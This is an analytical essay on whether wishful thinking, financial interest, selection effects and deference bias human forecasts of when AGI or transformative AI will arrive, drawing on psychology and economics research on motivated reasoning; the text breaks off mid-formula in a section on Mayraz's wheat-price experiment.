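# Do Motivated Reasoning and the Wish for Secret Knowledge Distort AI Timelines?

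## What timelines are and what would count as distortion

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability or effect on the world. Informed people disagree about the date by decades. Governments, investors and students choosing a career act on these forecasts, but few of them can check the reasoning from start to finish. So each side has also begun to explain the other's dates by what the other wants. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years are told that they are raising money or want a machine to save them from dying, while people who expect it after 2050 are told that they can't face what is coming.

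Either charge could be true of some people. Testing them requires carefully defined terms, because people who accuse each other of these things often mean different things by "AI", "when" and "bias".

### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wanted a word for what AI does to the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Since "on the scale of the industrial revolution" leaves much to judgement, he added a longer definition that any one of three developments would meet:

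- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at roughly human cost.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without being AGI. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still be useless at most other jobs.

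Neither term is precise. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades, so two people who give dates half a century apart may be answering different questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Even when the definition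 is fixed, the way a question is framed can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, though people often report only its median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 2040 for AGI. One expects steady progress and gives 5% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. The other thinks today's methods will either succeed soon or stall for a very long time, and gives 30% by 2030 and 65% by 2050. They would give very different advice to a minister who asks whether to prepare within four years. A wish could also lead a forecaster to move probability from the 2030s into the next few years without changing the median, and a researcher who compared only medians would miss the shift.

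Real forecasts differ in their medians as well. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. At the late end, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. AGI there means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no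 more than five times the cost of human labour.

Each forecast also has a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They clarified this only in August, when they acknowledged in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that earlier documents had implied the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming none. The panel's median forecast of 2050 assumes that most panellists will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median answers would put 40% on AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50% only some years later.

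Most of the gap probably remains after accounting for the definitions and conditions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% probability that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar for skill than the panel's, though it lacks the panel's limit on price. Timing explains part of the difference, because the panel answered half a year earlier and Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward sharply on evidence that appeared in between. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Motive might explain some of that disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't show that it does, since people can also weigh thin evidence differently without wanting a particular answer.

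### Motivated reasoning and four things that resemble it

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Psychologists contrast that wish with the wish to be accurate, and most people have some of each. Wishful thinking is the narrower case in which someone judges an outcome more likely because they want it.

Suppose the head of an AI company announces that AGI is two years away, but the evidence favours a later date. There are several possible explanations for her forecast. She may want it to be true and have read the evidence too favourably. She may privately expect AGI in ten years and say two because investors are listening. She may have founded the company because she already expected AGI soon, while people who didn't expect it chose other work. She may have taken the number from her chief scientist. Or she may have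 made a mistake in extrapolating from the data. Only the first explanation is motivated reasoning, because it is the only one in which a wish biases her own reading of the evidence.

Strategy changes what people say publicly without changing what they believe. Comparing their statements with what they do when their own money or time is at stake can reveal it. For example, a person who expects AGI in two years has little reason to sign a fifteen-year lease on an ordinary office. Strategy can make stated timelines longer as well as shorter. A professor who expects AGI in five years may say twenty to keep the department's respect. A gap between belief and statement isn't always dishonest, since a forecaster may publish a figure that leaves out what she picked up from colleagues so that readers don't count one opinion twice.

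A selection effect is a skew in a group's views that comes from who joins or who speaks, and it can arise even if no one reasons badly. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the research group AI Impacts argues that people who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, so experts as a group probably expect human-level AI too soon, by something like decades. Karnofsky had the same worry about the people who answer surveys on the subject. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts reasons that people with unusual views are more likely to publish them, which would overrepresent both very early and very late dates, and that people who expect AI soon feel more need to talk about it, which would skew published predictions early. These arguments rest on plausible behaviour, and the size of the skew is much less certain than its direction. Distinguishing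 selection from motivated reasoning would require knowing whether people held the early date before they joined the field or came to it afterwards.

Deference means adopting another person's forecast, or moving towards it, because you trust that person. It is often sensible. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo had to estimate how fast AI's boost to programmers' speed is growing. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested that the boost doubles about every three and a half months. He used five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought the growth was slower, and that made his forecast later. But deference passes on people's errors along with their knowledge. If a wish distorts one admired forecaster's timeline and a hundred people defer to him, their timelines will be distorted too, even if none of them shares the wish.

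Errors can also come from plain ignorance. People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (University of Kansas, 2024) describes experiments on it by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner. Meikle's example is a penny doubled 64 times, which people would intuitively turn down in favour of a billion dollars. The article puts the penny's final value at more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much. People can make that kind of mistake without any motive. Ignorance should shrink when someone supplies the missing fact or does the sum. But Meikle and Bonner found that people resisted unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which is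 harder to explain as an arithmetic error.

In practice, these explanations overlap. Someone may choose a field or decide whom to trust because of a wish, and selection or deference then shapes their forecast. The remedies still differ: better information helps people who are ignorant, and independent forecasts help counter deference, but neither does much about people who state whatever timeline benefits them.

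### The suspected motives

The table lists the motives that come up most often in these arguments and which way each would push a forecast if it had any effect.

| Suspected motive | What the person would like to be true | Would push the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hope of rescue from death | AI will cure ageing and disease while I am alive | Earlier |
| Funding | Investors or donors have good reason to pay now | Earlier |
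| Importance of one's work | My job bears on the largest event in history | Earlier |
| Pleasure in rare knowledge | I can see what almost nobody else sees | Earlier |
| Dread | Catastrophe, or the end of human superiority, will not come in my time | Later |
| Fear of looking like a crank | The respectable view is also the correct one | Later |
| Attachment to one's skills or field | What took me years to learn will stay hard for machines | Later |
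| Comfort of normality | My plans for a career, children and a pension still make sense | Later |

Some of the motives that push timelines later get less attention than they deserve, perhaps because "nothing much soon" hardly looks like a forecast. Meikle thinks that most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than humans, and so conclude that it won't happen. Sarma and colleagues warn government planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", which planners can do without having any opinion about AI.

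The directions in the table are the usual guesses, and several of them reverse in some circumstances. Hope of rescue pulls towards early dates only in someone who expects AI to turn out well. A professor whose grants depend on the idea that current methods will fail has a financial motive to predict a late date. And where nearly everyone expects AGI by 2030, someone who wants to hold a rare and knowing opinion may be drawn to 2060. One person can also have several motives at once. An early date makes a researcher who works on preventing AI disasters more important, but it may also frighten them, and the table doesn't show which feeling is stronger.

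Anyone with a list like this can therefore find a motive for any forecast, including their own.

### Three questions for the evidence

A charge of bias combines three claims that each need separate evidence. The first is that people who forecast AI hope, fear or profit in the way their critics say. The second is that this motive changes the forecast, so the same person with the same evidence would give a different date without it. The third is that the forecast is wrong.

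Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. A surgeon, for example, can badly want a patient to live and still give the true odds. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote both of the 2026 updates above, concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose their estimates, though they say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. That concession is relevant to whether a motive exists, but it doesn't show how far the motive shifted their dates, if at all.

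A forecast influenced by a wish can turn out to be more accurate than one based only on the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some milestone by 2030, but a hopeful forecaster says 35%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives, the hopeful forecast scores 0.42 and the evidence-based one 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.12 and 0.04. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecaster reasoned well. Detecting distortion takes many forecasts, or an experiment that changes the wish while keeping the evidence the same.

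Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI itself, only forecasts of smaller steps towards it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of such steps over the preceding 18 months and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, which is some evidence against the idea that selection makes them expect too much, at least over so short a period. Those who expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. They also have the most money at stake in early dates. A financial motive would produce this error, but so would strategy, and the error may have been small partly because they can see what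 is happening inside their own laboratories. Todd had a stake in the finding, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

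## How a motive could move a forecast, and what that would show

People can't usually believe something just because they want it to be true. If someone's hope that AI will cure ageing affects when she expects AGI, it has to do so by influencing which facts she remembers, which methods she chooses and how she judges studies. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how this could happen.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

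In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that motives work through ordinary reasoning, by affecting which memories, rules and standards people use. Psychologists at the time disagreed about what the experiments meant. Critics in the 1970s had argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without a motive. For example, a student who fails a test and calls it invalid may be protecting his pride, but if he has always done well on similar tests, he also has a good reason to doubt this one.

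In her account, people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational, and they accept it only if they can build a case that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". For example, wanting AGI to arrive by 2035 might lead a researcher to ask whether it will. People who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, so she looks for reasons to expect AGI by then. She remembers the failed predictions of sceptics and forgets those of enthusiasts. She extrapolates from test scores and doesn't ask how long earlier technologies took to spread. She checks the sample and assumptions of a study more carefully if it points to a later date than if it points to an earlier one. Each step would look reasonable to a colleague. She ends up with a sincere belief and an argument for it, and doesn't notice that a different wish would have led her to different memories and methods.

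Kunda had some evidence for each part of this process:

- **Memory.** She and two colleagues persuaded some people that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts.
- **Rules.** In another experiment, people estimated the chance that a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness claimed. People usually ignore how common green cars are when they answer this question. Those who answered as the green car company's lawyer took it into account, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare.
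- **Standards of proof.** An article about the dangers of caffeine to women convinced women who consumed a lot of it less than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but weren't at risk, showed no such difference. Nor did women when the article described the risk as minor.

The same research shows that wishes have a limited effect on judgment. Extraverts who learned that introversion was desirable rated themselves less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. In a second caffeine study, readers with a reason to reject the findings thought less of the methods, but could still tell the strong parts from the weak ones. If timelines work the same way, a wish might change a forecaster's date by some years but would rarely make her ignore a clear result.

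How far a wish can move someone's judgment depends partly on how many answers they can plausibly defend. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, because each person can choose the meaning that suits them. The tendency shrinks when experimenters supply a specific definition. "AGI" is at least as vague as "sensitive", and the evidence about when it will arrive is plentiful and mixed, so a forecaster can make a plausible case for many different dates.

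Careful reasoning doesn't reliably protect against this. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the methods of a study whose conclusion they disliked. Telling people to be objective didn't help, but the bias disappeared when they were asked how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Kunda suspected that a desire for accuracy could even increase the bias in someone who also wants a particular answer, because the extra effort might go into a better justification. Nobody had seriously tested the idea when she wrote, but some later research on political questions fits it. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes studies in which the people who scored best on tests of reflection and numeracy were less likely than others to explain away evidence on neutral topics, but more likely to do so on topics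 such as gun control. A long and technical timelines report may therefore be no less slanted than a short one.

Kunda's account has weaknesses that matter when applying it to AI forecasters. Many of the studies compared people who already differed, such as heavy and light coffee drinkers, so earlier beliefs could explain some of the results. Most of the evidence about what goes on in people's minds is indirect, and Kunda called the case for her mechanism "by no means ironclad". She also allowed that the wish might only lead people to ask the question. In that case, a forecaster who expects AGI by 2035 but has no feelings about it could search her memory in the same one-sided way, so finding a one-sided search wouldn't prove that a forecaster had a motive.

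### Beliefs that feel good or bad

Kunda explained how a wish could affect a belief, but her account doesn't predict by how much. Economists have tried to fill that gap by treating beliefs as things that people value. In standard economic theory, accurate beliefs serve people best because they lead to the best decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, point out that this omits the pleasure of looking forward to something. A person who expects to be rich next year is happier today, whether or not the money comes, but she also spends too much. In their model, people unconsciously balance this pleasure against the harm from bad decisions, and so hold the beliefs that make their lives happiest on average.

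Bénabou and Tirole add that a belief can be useful as well as pleasant. Confidence keeps people working on long projects, and sincere belief in a project makes it easier to convince others. They also describe how people protect such beliefs. People avoid sources that might bring bad news, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they decline a free and accurate test. They explain bad news away. They also act to reassure themselves, like a sick person who takes on strenuous tasks as proof that nothing is wrong.

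A formula simpler than either pair of economists used shows the central idea. Let q be the probability of AGI by 2035 that the evidence supports, and let p be the probability that a person settles on. The person's mind picks the p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

aVp − c(p − q)²/2

V is how much the person wants AGI by 2035, and it is negative if they dread it. The weight a is how much their feelings count, and c is how much errors cost them. So the first term is the pleasure or pain of expecting the event, and the second is the cost of being wrong, which grows with the square of the error. The quantity is largest where its slope is zero, that is, where aV − c(p − q) = 0. Rearranging gives:

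p = q + aV/c

If the evidence supports 30% and aV/c is 0.10, a hopeful person will believe 40%. Someone who dreads AGI just as strongly will believe 20%. They have the same evidence, but their beliefs differ by 20 percentage points.

The formula also shows why small biases are tempting. If c is 1 and aV is 0.10, raising the belief from 30% to 31% brings 0.001 units of pleasure at a cost of 0.00005, a twentieth as much. Raising it to 40% brings 0.010 at a cost of 0.005, which is the largest net gain possible. At 50% both are 0.020, so the person gains nothing. Brunnermeier and Parker get the same pattern in their fuller model, where the cost comes from the bad decisions themselves. People who start from accurate beliefs gain noticeably from a little optimism and lose almost nothing.

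This theory is falsifiable because it predicts that the shift follows the sign of V. Among people with the same evidence, those who hope for AGI should give earlier dates and those who dread it should give later ones. Experimenters have tested similar predictions in the laboratory, where they can randomly assign what people wish for. Testing real forecasters is harder because a researcher has to find out what they want without inferring it from their forecasts, and has to ask about the right event. For example, someone who thinks AGI would be wonderful in 2060, after decades of work on safety, but disastrous in 2030 has a negative V for "AGI by 2030", even if she looks forward to AGI in general.

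A forecast can also affect how much dread a person feels. Someone who concludes from the evidence that AGI is five years away has more reason to be frightened than someone who expects it in fifty. So if a survey finds that the most frightened people give the earliest dates, their dread may result from their forecasts. The finding would still be evidence against dread as the main influence on their timelines, because dread alone should have made the dates later.

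Bénabou and Tirole describe an exception to the rule about signs. A good student may persuade himself that the next exam will be unusually hard, because otherwise he won't study. They call this "defensive pessimism". A researcher who works on preventing AI disasters could likewise find it easier to work hard if she expects AGI by 2030, even though she dreads it. Adding a term to the formula for the usefulness of a belief would cover her case. But dread could then move a forecast in either direction, so a theorist could explain any date after the fact unless he said in advance which people the exception applies to.

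A forecaster's willingness to change her mind doesn't show that she is unbiased either. In the formula, p moves one for one with q. If new evidence raises q from 30% to 45%, the hopeful forecaster goes from 40% to 55%, and her update looks correct even though both forecasts are too high. Bénabou and Tirole expect a more visible pattern, in which people accept good news almost at face value and respond too little to bad news. A hopeful forecaster would then readily move her predicted date earlier when progress is fast, but be reluctant to move it later when progress stalls. A long enough series of dated forecasts from the same person could reveal this asymmetry, but not a constant bias.

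People's motives also depend on what they have already invested. Bénabou and Tirole argue that someone with a large investment they can't easily sell, such as a house or a specialised skill, has a stronger motive to believe it will keep its value. They cite an experiment in which pairs of people read the same file on a traffic accident and predicted what the judge had awarded. The two sides' predictions differed widely when people learned which side they would represent before reading the file, and far less when they learned it afterwards. If the same bias affects AI timelines, it should be larger in people who studied the evidence only after taking a job at an AI company, or after building a career on the view that current methods will fail.

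Brunnermeier and Parker show that such stakes can divide people who start out identical. In one of their numerical examples, investors with the same tastes can bet for or against an asset that has a 75% chance of paying off. About 78% of them come to believe the chance is 82%, and bet on it. The rest believe it is 38%, and bet against it. Nobody believes the true figure, because each group's error makes its own bet more enjoyable. A career differs from a financial bet, and nobody has fitted this model to AI researchers. But the model shows that two confident camps could form without any difference in evidence, intelligence or temperament. Bénabou has also modelled groups in which one member's denial makes denial more attractive to the others.

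### Why mistaken timelines cost forecasters little

In the formula, the size of the shift depends on c, the penalty for errors. If c is halved, the hopeful person's forecast rises from 40% to 50%, and the fearful person's falls from 20% to 10%. So it matters a great deal whether forecasters are penalized for their mistakes.

Research on expert judgement helps here, though it addressed a different question. Some psychologists had found experts impressive and others had found them poor. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of the disagreement to which experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had looked at stable subjects such as physics. In his account, experts do well when problems repeat, are fairly predictable and come with feedback, but badly when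 the subject keeps changing and they can't agree on what they are looking at.

Daniel Kahneman was known for work on the errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for a tradition that admires the intuition of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its patterns. Larrick and Feiler set a stricter requirement in *Expertise in Decision Making*. They write that people need immediate and accurate feedback, and that experience can give them accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

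Weather forecasters meet these conditions. Brunnermeier and Parker mention them, along with the people who set published gambling odds, as professionals whose predictions are very accurate. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, and has 365 results after a year. Someone who in 2026 gives 2045 as her median date for AGI may wait 19 years for a single result, which is weak evidence of how well she reasoned. The world also changes in the meantime, so what she learns from that result may not apply to the next technology.

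Kahneman, Klein and the others were explaining how people acquire skill, or fail to. Their conditions give a reason to doubt intuitive AI timelines of every length, even those of people with no motive. But missing feedback also removes a penalty that would discourage forecasters from believing what they wish. This second point is a fairly safe inference from the economic models. Bénabou and Tirole say directly that people's desires are more likely to distort their beliefs when being wrong does them little harm.

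Vague definitions make a failed forecast even easier to defend. A forecaster who said "AGI by 2026" can claim that today's systems qualify, or explain that she meant something more demanding. In a study that Kunda describes, sports fans lost faith in their team after it lost, unless researchers reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. A forecaster whose date has passed can usually find a similar excuse, such as a chip shortage or a new regulation.

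Forecasters also have less to fear from being wrong when the date they give is far off. Someone who says 2028 will face awkward questions in two years, but someone who says 2075 may never face any unless AGI arrives early. Considering this factor alone, a wish for a late date should bias forecasts more than a wish for an early one.

Some people, however, do suffer for their errors. Economists often argue that voters can hold foolish political opinions without harming themselves because a single vote almost never decides an election. Bénabou and Tirole reply that opinions have social consequences as well, and the same is true of timelines. A forecaster who publishes precise definitions and short-range predictions risks her reputation, and an investor risks his money. A parent who spends a child's university fund in the belief that AI will soon make degrees worthless has a great deal to lose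 by being wrong. According to the model, the same wish should distort these people's beliefs less than those of someone who gives a date at a dinner party.

### What a motive proves

Even if a critic shows that a company founder badly wants AGI to come soon, and that little kept that wish from influencing his forecast, the forecast could still be right. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. A mathematician who wants to win a prize can still produce a valid proof, and anyone who can follow the proof can check it without considering the prize. Similarly, if the founder presents data on how fast his company's systems are improving, and outsiders can check the data, his shares in the company have no bearing on whether the data are correct.

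But most people who hear a timeline have to rely on testimony, which means believing something partly because a particular person said it. Testimony's value as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have said something different if the facts were different. A motive can affect whether they would have, so it is not a fallacy to take it into account.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will come soon. In 1,000 situations like hers, AGI would come soon in 250 and not in the other 750. Suppose also that a neutral adviser says "soon" 70% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The adviser would then say "soon" correctly 175 times and mistakenly 150 times, so when the adviser says "soon", the chance that it's true is 175 out of 325, or 54%.

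Suppose that in her place we have someone who profits from early dates and says "soon" 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. He says "soon" correctly 225 times and mistakenly 450 times, so the chance that he is right when he says it is 225 out of 675, or 33%.

His interest makes his statement much less informative, but the statement still raises the listener's probability. Even if he would say "soon" whatever the facts were, her probability would stay at 25%. It would fall below that only if he were more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true, and a financial interest gives no reason to expect that. A speaker's financial interest is therefore at most a reason to ignore what he says, not to believe the opposite.

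The same man says "not soon" in only 25 of the 250 situations where AGI comes soon, and in 300 of the other 750. If he says it, the chance that AGI comes soon drops to 25 out of 325, or about 8%. The neutral adviser's "not soon" would have lowered it only to 11%. This is why a statement against interest, a claim that goes against what would benefit its speaker, deserves special attention.

The reasoning applies equally to people who benefit from late dates. A professor whose reputation depends on the failure of current methods might say "soon" 40% of the time when AGI is coming soon and 10% of the time when it isn't. The table starts with a listener who thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will come soon, and gives the listener's updated probability after hearing each statement.

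| Speaker | After "soon" | After "not soon" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral adviser | 54% | 11% |
| Founder who profits from early dates | 33% | 8% |
| Professor who profits from late dates | 57% | 18% |

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. A listener who knows that the founder owns shares knows which way to adjust, but not whether he says "soon" 60% of the time when it is false, or 25%. She would need a record of his earlier claims, and for AGI itself no such record exists. If she takes the founder for a neutral adviser, she will put the probability at 54% when it should be 33%. If she wrongly suspects a neutral adviser of owning shares, she will make the opposite error.

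More speakers add evidence only if they reach their conclusions independently. If three founders with the same interest each concluded "soon" on their own, together they would raise her probability to about 53%, nearly as high as one neutral adviser would. If two of them were repeating the third, her probability should stay at 33%.

Finding out that the founder is sincere would not solve the listener's problem, because he may have persuaded himself first. Bénabou and Tirole cite the hypothesis that humans evolved the ability to deceive themselves because it makes them better at convincing others. The listener needs to know how often he says "soon" when it is false, and self-deception can raise that rate as much as lying can.

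Motives still matter a little even when a forecaster gives a full argument. If Kunda is right, wishes bias reasoning largely through what people fail to remember or look for. A forecast with correct facts and valid steps could therefore still be years off because the forecaster never considered some of the evidence. A reader who checks each step still relies on the forecaster not to have missed anything important. Knowing the forecaster's motive helps her decide which omitted evidence to look for, namely evidence on the other side. If she searches properly and finds none, the motive gives her little further reason for doubt.

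Listeners have wishes too, and can be selective about which speakers' interests they allow for. Suppose that the founder says "soon", the professor says "not soon", and they reached their views independently. A listener who allows for both interests stays at her original 25%, because the two statements cancel out. If she would like AI to be far away, she may allow for the founder's shares but not the professor's reputation, and end up at 16%. If she would like it to be close, she may do the reverse and end up at 44%.

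## Experiments on wishful thinking and dread

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether wishes change forecasts by giving people a reason to want one outcome while keeping the evidence the same. Their experiments have used playing cards, competitions, wheat prices and electric shocks. The evidence for wishful thinking is less consistent than its reputation suggests, and the results depend a lot on what the experimenters asked and whether people were hoping for something good or fearing something bad.

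### Cards, darts and the stock market

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the experiments in which researchers varied what people wanted and people could not influence the result. The oldest design comes from a 1951 study by Marks. Children heard what share of a pack were picture cards, then said whether they expected to draw one. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Irwin repeated the experiment with students in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, students predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% of the time when it would lose them.

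Across 12 samples with 841 adults in total, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds that people would predict it by 2.26. That is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people predicting it. But in the nine samples where experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people in these experiments judge the chances realistically but guess in a biased way. If half the cards are marked, "marked" and "unmarked" are equally good guesses, so a person may as well name the one she wants. The effect does seem largest when half are marked. If this explanation is right, asking people whether AGI will arrive by 2035 should produce more wishful answers than asking how likely that is.

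Krizan and Windschitl also point out that people who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability. AI forecasters have no such known proportion to report, so the null result for probabilities is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts than it looks.

The review found only seven experiments on less artificial events, and four of them detected a bias. In the five that reported enough detail, the average effect was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. For example, Price put people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. Bar-Hillel and Budescu promised people a lottery ticket either if the Dow Jones index moved by at least 20 points in a week or if it didn't, and found no effect on the probabilities they gave. They had also offered a prize for accuracy,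 which may have suppressed the bias.

One of the seven fits Kunda's view that people need some evidence before they can believe what they want. Klein told people that they would win $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round contest. Their wishes didn't affect their beliefs about who would win when they knew nothing about how the contest was going, but did once they learned who had won the first round.

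### Football fans who were paid to be right

People who make hopeful predictions may not believe them. A fan who says his team will win on Sunday may just be showing loyalty, since he loses nothing by being wrong. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested this by offering 770 American football fans a reward for correctly predicting the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the others predicted a game between teams they had no strong feelings about. The reward was a $5 gift certificate for some people and a $50 one for others.

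Bookmakers' point spreads, which predict results very well, showed which team was stronger. The odds of picking the stronger team were 4.5 times as high for its supporters as for neutral fans, and about a fifth as high for supporters of the weaker team as for neutral fans. The larger prize made little difference. When $5 was at stake, 81% of supporters picked their own team, compared with 76% when $50 was at stake, a gap that could easily be chance.

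Simmons and Massey then looked only at the 313 people who seemed to believe their predictions. These people said they genuinely expected their pick to win, gave it more than a 50% chance, would be surprised if it lost, and were extremely motivated to be accurate. The bias was somewhat smaller among them but still large. Some fans probably predicted a win out of loyalty, but most of the optimism seems to have been sincere.

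Feedback didn't reduce wishful thinking either. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected football fans' predictions every week for a season, and the fans were as optimistic about their own teams after four months as after four weeks. This counts against the idea that forecasters believe what they like about AGI mainly because they get no feedback, since the fans got a clear result every week. But unlike weather forecasters, the fans didn't risk losing their jobs for being wrong.

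The football studies are good evidence of sincere bias, but weaker evidence that wishes cause it, because nobody assigned the fans to their teams. A supporter may have read more about his team's strengths than a neutral fan has, or listened for years to local commentators who overrate it. In research at Oxford University, fans' forecasts for their own teams added up to more wins than the league's schedule allows. This proves that fans as a group expect too much, but the cause could be what they have read and heard rather than what they want.

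### Different conclusions from the same evidence

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised a similar objection to much of the research on political reasoning. In a typical study, people on the left and right read the same evidence, and each side finds it more convincing when it supports their own party's view. Researchers often conclude that party loyalty biased their judgment. But the two sides usually held different beliefs about the subject before the study, and that alone can lead people to judge the same evidence differently.

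It can be sensible to trust a source less when it contradicts what you already believe. If a bathroom scale shows that you weigh 20 kilograms, you should doubt the scale. Suppose that two researchers read in a report that progress towards AGI is speeding up. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the report's authors are competent, in which case they are right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are no better than chance. The first researcher already thought it 80% likely that progress was speeding up, and the second thought it 20% likely. By the rules of probability, the first should now think it 60% likely that the authors are competent, and the second only 34%. An observer who saw only their verdicts on the report might accuse both of motivated reasoning, even though neither was influenced by what they wanted to be true.

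The same objection applies to the capital punishment experiment that Kunda described, because supporters and opponents of the death penalty started with different beliefs about whether it deters murder. The objection also applies to most accusations of bias about AI timelines. An AI company employee may dismiss a sceptical study because they want AGI soon, or because they have seen things at work that make the study look wrong.

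An experimenter can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who gains from an outcome and who loses. The two groups will have the same prior beliefs on average, so a consistent difference between their forecasts must come from what they stand to gain or lose.

Even then, the stake may not affect predictions through desire. In an experiment described in *Predicting World Cup results*, people who would be paid if a randomly chosen football team won its next match gave that team a higher chance than people who would be paid if it lost. But people also gave a team a higher chance when the researchers drew attention to it without offering any money. Simply thinking about an outcome may therefore make it seem more likely. This could lead people who work on AGI to expect it sooner, whether they hope for it or dread it, because they think about it all day.

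### Farmers and bakers

The experiment in Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2011) looks a lot like forecasting technology from a trend. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of what he described as wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and asked them to predict the price at a later date. He randomly assigned half to be "Farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, and the rest to be "Bakers", who would earn more if it was low. Everyone could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

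Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, on a scale that ran from £4,000 to £16,000. This excludes 13 students who admitted to shading their answers; including them reduces the gap to £390. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the disagreements among students with the same role. Once differences between the charts are set aside, a student's role explained only about 2% of the variation in predictions.

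Mayraz used the accuracy bonus to compare two theories of wishful thinking. One is Brunnermeier and Parker's trade-off between pleasure and accuracy. When beliefs follow a bell curve, their model predicts that a wish moves the forecast by

shift = w × (stake × variance) / bonus

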